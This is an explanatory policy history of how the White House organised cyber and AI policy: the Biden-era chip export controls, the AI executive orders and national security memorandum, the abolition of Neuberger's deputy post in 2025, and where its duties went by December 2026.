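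In December 2024, another rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors quickly, and to more chipmaking equipment. The administration's last major step, on January 13, 2025, was to limit AI chip sales worldwide. About 18 close allies could buy with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps, and existing bans on sales to China and other adversaries remained. The limits were meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that wider sales make smuggling more likely, but tighter limits leave markets that Chinese companies might fill. The next administration dropped the rule.

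The controls changed which chips China could buy but did not end the trade. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of the company's total sales fell from 21 percent to 13 percent. Estevez expected the controls only to slow China's development of advanced models, not to stop it.

Neither The Wire China's history of the chip export controls nor the Carnegie Endowment's describes Neuberger as having any part in them. Both mention officials well below her rank, such as McGuire, so they would probably have mentioned her if she had played a leading role. She may have attended some of the meetings, but Chhabra, Sullivan and Raimondo are the officials who appear in the accounts of the main decisions.

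### The commitments, the order and the memorandum

From 2023, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led much of the White House's work on AI. He was an assistant to the president, one grade above Neuberger. Buchanan became the White House special adviser on AI and helped draft the administration's main AI policies. Exactly how they divided the writing is not public.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. The security commitments were to test models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, to let outsiders report flaws, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. The companies also promised ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The government set no penalty for breaking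 the commitments. These subjects overlapped with Neuberger's work, but her part in the talks is unclear.

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report on the training, security and safety tests of their most powerful models. The requirement applied to general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more than any model was then known to have used. The order also created a White House AI Council, chaired by Reed. Its members included the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director, but the order did not list Neuberger's post.

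Biden's order put Sullivan and Reed in charge of preparing a national security memorandum on AI. In June 2024, Chhabra and a second White House official said it was coming soon, according to The Washington Times (2024). Biden signed it on October 24, and Sullivan presented it the same day in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*. Under the memorandum, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to arrange voluntary tests of new models with their makers. The NSA would run classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would look for nuclear risks.

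A framework issued with the memorandum barred military and intelligence agencies from certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. Chhabra had disclosed in June that China did not accept the American position on this, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

The memorandum gave an important job to the NSA, Neuberger's old agency. This is weak evidence that she shaped the memorandum, because the NSA was the obvious choice for classified cyber tests regardless of who drafted it.

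### AI in cyber defence

AI made Neuberger's cyber work both easier and harder. An AI system can look for software flaws by reading a program's code, generating unusual inputs until something breaks, and tracing the failure back to the mistake. It can then write a fix and check that the program still runs. Attackers only need to find the flaw, so defenders gain most if they find it first and get the fix installed quickly.

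In August 2023 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a two-year contest for systems that could find and fix software flaws without human help. An executive order that October also had the Defense and Homeland Security departments test AI on flaws in government software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported in July 2024 that AI tools worked best alongside existing ones, and that the improvement was sometimes too small to justify training staff to use them. A year later the systems in DARPA's final found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43, and also found 18 real flaws.

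Fraud was a more immediate problem, since criminals could copy a voice from a short recording and use it to ask a relative or an employer for money. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that existing robocall law covered AI-generated voices, so callers needed the recipient's consent. The October order had the Commerce Department study ways to label AI-generated material and trace its origin, though labels do little against criminals who remove them or use tools that never add them.

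At the October 2023 meeting of the ransomware initiative, Neuberger announced a project to use AI to look for criminal money in cryptocurrency records. These records are public, but the money is hard to trace because the records are enormous and gangs pass their payments through many accounts to hide their origin.

The October order required the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to assess the risks of AI. Homeland Security's April 2024 guidelines divided these risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design of AI systems. A power company might face all three, including a design failure if it relied on a faulty model to predict demand. The Treasury found in March 2024 that small banks were at a disadvantage because they had too little data of their own to train good fraud detectors.

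Neuberger's clearest legacy on AI is in Biden's January 2025 cyber order, which she presented to reporters. It directed the Energy Department, after DARPA's contest ended, to start a trial of AI for defending energy networks. It also directed the Pentagon to set up a program that used advanced AI models for cyber defence. Other agencies were to release data for researchers and fund work on the security of code written by AI. Agencies also had to track flaws in AI systems as they did for other software. Trump's June 2025 order kept the data release and flaw tracking but removed the energy trial, the Pentagon program and the research priorities.

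### Neuberger on AI and spying

Neuberger set out her views on intelligence work in *Spy vs. AI*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2025 as she was leaving office. In the early 1950s, she wrote, American spies had only old German photographs of much of the Soviet Union and no aircraft that could safely take new ones. The government responded with the U-2 spy plane, which within a few years was photographing Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Neuberger argued that the United States now needed a similar effort with AI and could again draw on a strong private sector.

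She thought large language models could help analysts get better information to decision-makers faster. She expected adversaries to use the same technology to expose American operations, so she believed the United States had to be first to benefit from AI and first to protect itself. She also wanted it to be first to use AI "in line with the laws and values of a democracy". These aims can conflict, because a race discourages taking the time to check a tool for errors or unlawful surveillance.

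The U-2 is an imperfect comparison because the government ordered that plane and controlled who flew it, whereas AI companies sell their models to customers around the world. An advantage from AI would have to come largely from secret data and from how well the agencies use the models. Human sources may also remain valuable, as Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, which cites a 2025 piece by Neuberger. Mulligan also notes that the CIA was already worrying about Soviet AI in 1964.

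### One lead or several

The Center for a New American Security had proposed a single technology deputy. With one in place, Congress, companies and foreign governments would have known whom to ask, and one official could have weighed a chip rule against its effects on research or cyber defence.

Under Biden's arrangement, no official below Sullivan was clearly responsible for the whole problem of AI model theft. Reed and Buchanan worked on policies that asked companies to protect model weights, Neuberger's staff dealt with Chinese hackers, and the export control process produced the worldwide chip rule, which also restricted transfers of some weights abroad. Even a deputy in charge of all the NSC's technology work would have needed Reed's agreement, because Reed did not work for Sullivan.

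Chip controls needed people who could spend years on one subject. The first rule took more than 18 months and still left a gap that Nvidia could use. During the same period, Neuberger was dealing with SolarWinds, the Colonial Pipeline attack and Russia's attacks on Ukraine. A single deputy responsible for both cyber and chips might have left chips to a specialist anyway, or neglected them whenever hackers shut down something important. For the chip rules, separate teams were probably the better choice. But the titles were confusing, because the deputy for "emerging technology" did not lead the administration's best-known policy on it.

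## Abolition in 2025 and where the duties went

Neuberger left the White House on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, and later joined the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trump then eliminated her post, according to The Record, and did not need a vote in Congress to do so.

The administration does not appear to have given a reason for abolishing the post. The White House did not respond to The Record's request for comment, and the explanations in its article came from outside experts. Lewis, for example, inferred from Trump's choice of a political ally as National Cyber Director that the director would now run cyber policy. That is plausible, but it rests only on the appointment. When Bolton cut the coordinator's job in 2018, a spokesman argued that fewer layers would mean less bureaucracy. Trump's aides may have reasoned the same way about Neuberger's post in 2025,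 but no official is on record saying so.

### The cuts to the NSC staff

A much larger reduction followed on January 22, when White House officials told 160 staff members on loan from the departments to clear their desks, as Curlee recounts in *The Purge* (2026). Curlee, then the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs, lost that job in April and so has a personal stake in the account.

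Alexei Bulazel became the NSC's senior director for cyber. Seldon's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role* described the job as covering federal cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bulazel had worked on cyber policy at the NSC in 2020 and 2021 and then as a security architect at Oracle. As the NSC's top cyber official, he was a special assistant to the president, the same grade Rob Joyce had held in 2018 and one below Neuberger's.

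On April 2 the far-right activist Laura Loomer met Trump and gave him a list of officials she considered enemies. Trump dismissed several people, including the director of the NSA and David Feith, whom he had appointed only months earlier to Chhabra's old job as senior director for technology and national security. On May 1 Trump removed Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, and Waltz's deputy. Marco Rubio became acting adviser while remaining secretary of state. Dozens more staff left, and by June the NSC had fewer than 50 policy experts, according to Curlee, compared with 186 at the end of Biden's term.

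The administration later closed Feith's directorate and replaced it with a supply chain security team, The Wire China reported. In July the State Department shut its office for emerging technology, which had helped coordinate policy on chips and AI.

Curlee writes that the White House chief of staff suspended the NSC's interagency meetings in the first weeks of the administration, and that they could restart only with the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Regular meetings at the assistant secretary level never resumed. Neuberger's influence had come largely from her power to call departments together, so a successor with the same title would have had much less influence.

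### Cyber policy after Neuberger

ONCD was already responsible for national cyber strategy under Biden. The 2025 change affected the defensive policy that Neuberger's staff had kept. Lewis expected ONCD to lead, with the NSC handling foreign policy and offensive operations and CISA handling defence at home. Montgomery thought this would free ONCD to do the job Congress had given it.

Trump chose Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director in February 2025. Cairncross had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and run a foreign aid agency, but he had no background in cyber security. His supporters valued his closeness to the president, which Harry Coker had lacked. The Senate did not confirm him until August, so the office that was supposed to lead had no confirmed head for more than six months. The White House called him Trump's "principal advisor" on cyber policy and strategy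 in its notice, *U.S. Senate Confirms Sean Cairncross as the National Cyber Director*.

The evidence for the NSC's turn to offence is weaker. Lewis based his view on the people Trump hired, including Bulazel, Emily Goldman and JD Work. Montgomery expected more offence because Waltz had said that was the goal. Waltz had left by May, and little about the team's later work is public. ONCD also did not leave offence entirely to the NSC. In its seven-page national strategy of March 2026, it promised to defeat attackers "before they breach our networks and systems". Six months later Cairncross was arguing that companies should help the government deter cybercrime, as Geller (2026) reported in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program*.

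Cairncross also worked on the security of water utilities, which Neuberger had tried to bring under federal inspection. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reports that his office offered security help to utilities in Texas and began a six-month trial for rural hospitals in South Carolina. Voluntary help avoids the kind of lawsuit that stopped the EPA's plan, but the Texas offer leaves out most of the country's water systems, at least until the government expands it.

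Other offices besides ONCD also shaped cyber policy. Curlee writes that Miller's homeland security staff handled cyber along with immigration and counterterrorism, and that White House sources thought it ran far more smoothly than the NSC. The NSC also kept some formal duties. According to the White House, under the June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence systems, a member of the NSC staff chairs the interagency committee responsible for securing those systems. That committee and the NSA cover part of Neuberger's old quantum work, while CISA and NIST deal with civilian agencies. No single White House official appears to be in charge of all of it.

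### Fewer people decide on chips

AI and chip policy moved further from the NSC than cyber policy did. The main figures in 2025 were David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio signed the introduction to the administration's AI plan that July. A former State Department official told The Wire China that decisions ended up with a few people at the White House and Commerce, "particularly Lutnick and Sacks".

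The Trump administration decided early on to drop Biden's worldwide limits on AI chip sales. Sacks wrote on X in May 2025 that the rule "must go" because it blocked legitimate sales to countries that would take reasonable security precautions. Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. Commerce may have made the decision before Sacks wrote, but he was clearly one of the people with influence over the policy.

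Trump made the next large decision himself. His administration had restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip less powerful than the H100, and of a similar chip from AMD. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had appealed to Trump directly, and in August 2025 Trump agreed to let both companies sell the chips in return for 15 percent of the revenue. When reporters asked about a more advanced chip, Trump said he expected Huang to come and see him again.

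An administration official defended the result to The Wire China by saying that H20 sales now needed a licence, which Biden had not required. That is true, but the restriction had become something to trade. Biden's officials had insisted that chip controls served only national security, partly to persuade allies to join them. That argument is harder to make to the Dutch or the Japanese once the US government takes a share of the sales.

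Weeks after Trump announced the agreement, officials had not written the 15 percent payment into any rule, and Nvidia said some licences would let it ship without paying. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would normally work out such details, had lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff. Officials elsewhere had drafted controls on chip design software without the bureau's staff.

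In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. This was a larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because Biden's first chip rule was meant to keep the H100 out of China. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider licences for such chips case by case.

By mid-2026 the group around Trump had changed again. Sacks had moved to co-chairing the president's science and technology advisory council, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among those leading on AI. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on much of Sacks's work. Nobody on the list worked for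 the NSC, though it included Cabinet members who attend NSC meetings.

### The order on testing new models

In the spring of 2026, officials were preparing an executive order on the most capable AI models. The government wanted to examine these models before release because they could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The subject combined cyber security with emerging technology, so under Biden it would have fallen within Neuberger's title, even if Reed had led the drafting.

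Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 at an event with executives from the large AI companies, but he called off the signing that day. He disliked "certain aspects" of the text, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), and reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and others in the industry. Some reports named Elon Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, among the callers, but Musk said he had not spoken to Trump until after the decision.

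A White House official told The Daily Beast (*Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*) that Sacks wanted a lighter approach, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the order too weak. Cairncross was "caught in the middle". NSC committees exist to bring out such disagreements before a text reaches the president, and it is a bad sign that officials were still arguing after the guests had been invited. A deputy national security adviser could have made sure that Sacks's objections came up in April, but Sacks could telephone Trump whenever he liked and might still have made the call in May.

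Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It works in stages:

- The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.
- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that standard. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
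- The developer and the agencies can then choose those partners together. A power company, for instance, might use early access to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers could use the same model.

Cairncross had helped to shape the executive order, but it gave him only a consulting role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design the details and had to consult him, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains. ONCD had expected a larger role. The May draft would reportedly have made it one of the agencies deciding which models to review, according to PYMNTS's *White House Cyber Policy Official Plans Exit*.

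Mondaq noted that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review period. The final text rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Mondaq suggested that companies might still feel obliged to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation or attract security officials' attention.

Companies had a stronger reason to worry the following week, when Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the result as a licensing regime that could eventually reach other companies. Although the President had just signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his commerce secretary had used export controls to require permission. Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic over the summer, and the company released new versions of both models in November.

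The dispute also exposed a struggle over who was in charge. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. Neuberger's old post might not have settled this struggle, because a deputy cannot overrule a treasury secretary. The NSCAI had made much the same point in 2020.

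### A new director and a new task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence since August, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and reports to Trump and Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it with him. Days earlier, the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary security accord, and Cairncross was assigned to help lead the group that tracked it.

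Cairncross left six weeks later. Sources told Isenstadt and Curi (2026), for *Scoop*, that the exit was amicable. They said he did not want to serve another two years and was giving Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took control of the Senate in January. But *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a source who said Trump had "fully supported" firing him. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) cites reports that Miller had pushed for the change because Cairncross lacked the credentials. Both accounts may be partly true, since an official who knows he is losing support has good reason to leave on friendly terms.

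On November 19 Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. She had run security at Unilever and Estée Lauder, which gave her the professional experience Cairncross lacked. Four days later the White House said Trump would nominate her for the permanent job. She could not be both nominee and acting director (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*), so Clayton became acting director and Davies became his senior adviser.

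| Work | Main holder under Biden | Holder in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber strategy | ONCD | ONCD, with Clayton as acting director |
| Defensive cyber policy | Neuberger's staff | Mainly ONCD, with some influence from Miller's staff |
| Offensive cyber policy | Neuberger's staff | The NSC cyber team; it is unclear whether Bulazel still leads it |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Neuberger, with the science office on research | The NSA for military and intelligence systems; CISA and NIST for civilian agencies |
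| Coordination of AI policy | Reed | Clayton's task force |
| Chip export controls | Chhabra's directorate, with Commerce | Commerce and Trump himself |

Clayton was thus responsible for more of the field than Neuberger had been. He took over during a series of technical failures, including a nationwide halt to flights and trouble on the NSA's classified network. Officials said they saw no sign of a coordinated attack and blamed the failures on a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

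### Speed against expertise

Officials have said little in public to defend these changes as a whole. The closest to an official defence came from a State Department spokesperson, who said the department's own reorganisation had "streamlined decision-making" and cut duplication. The same argument can apply to the NSC. Biden's critics complained that his staff was slow and took decisions away from the departments, and the first chip rule did take more than 18 months. Trump's AI order reappeared 12 days after he postponed it.

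Another advantage of making the National Cyber Director the single cyber lead is that Congress has more influence over that job than it had over Neuberger's. Harrell also expected a stronger ONCD to remove conflicting rules for private companies. However, the quarrel between Cairncross and Bessent suggests that abolishing one post did not end the duplication.

Critics worry more about the loss of specialist staff. One former official compared the chip controls without their specialists to "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Biden's first chip rule set the wrong limit on connection speed even though a dedicated team worked on it, and a smaller staff is more likely to miss such details. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the NSC under Trump and Biden, said the council's role as a balanced adviser was "either inoperative or, at best, really starved".

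Curlee argues that without a neutral convenor each department follows its own preferences, and the president never hears about some of his options. Curlee's main examples are tariffs and the war with Iran, so they are weaker evidence about cyber or AI. Clayton's three jobs raise the problem more directly, because he speaks for the intelligence agencies, which may want to keep a software flaw secret, and also leads the office that is supposed to put defence first. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he already worked closely with ONCD, the NSC and the NSA, which should help him coordinate but does not make him neutral.

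Curlee wants a future president to restore the full hierarchy of meetings and a policy staff of 100 to 200, and wants Congress to consider protecting the NSC by law. The proposal does not include restoring Neuberger's post.
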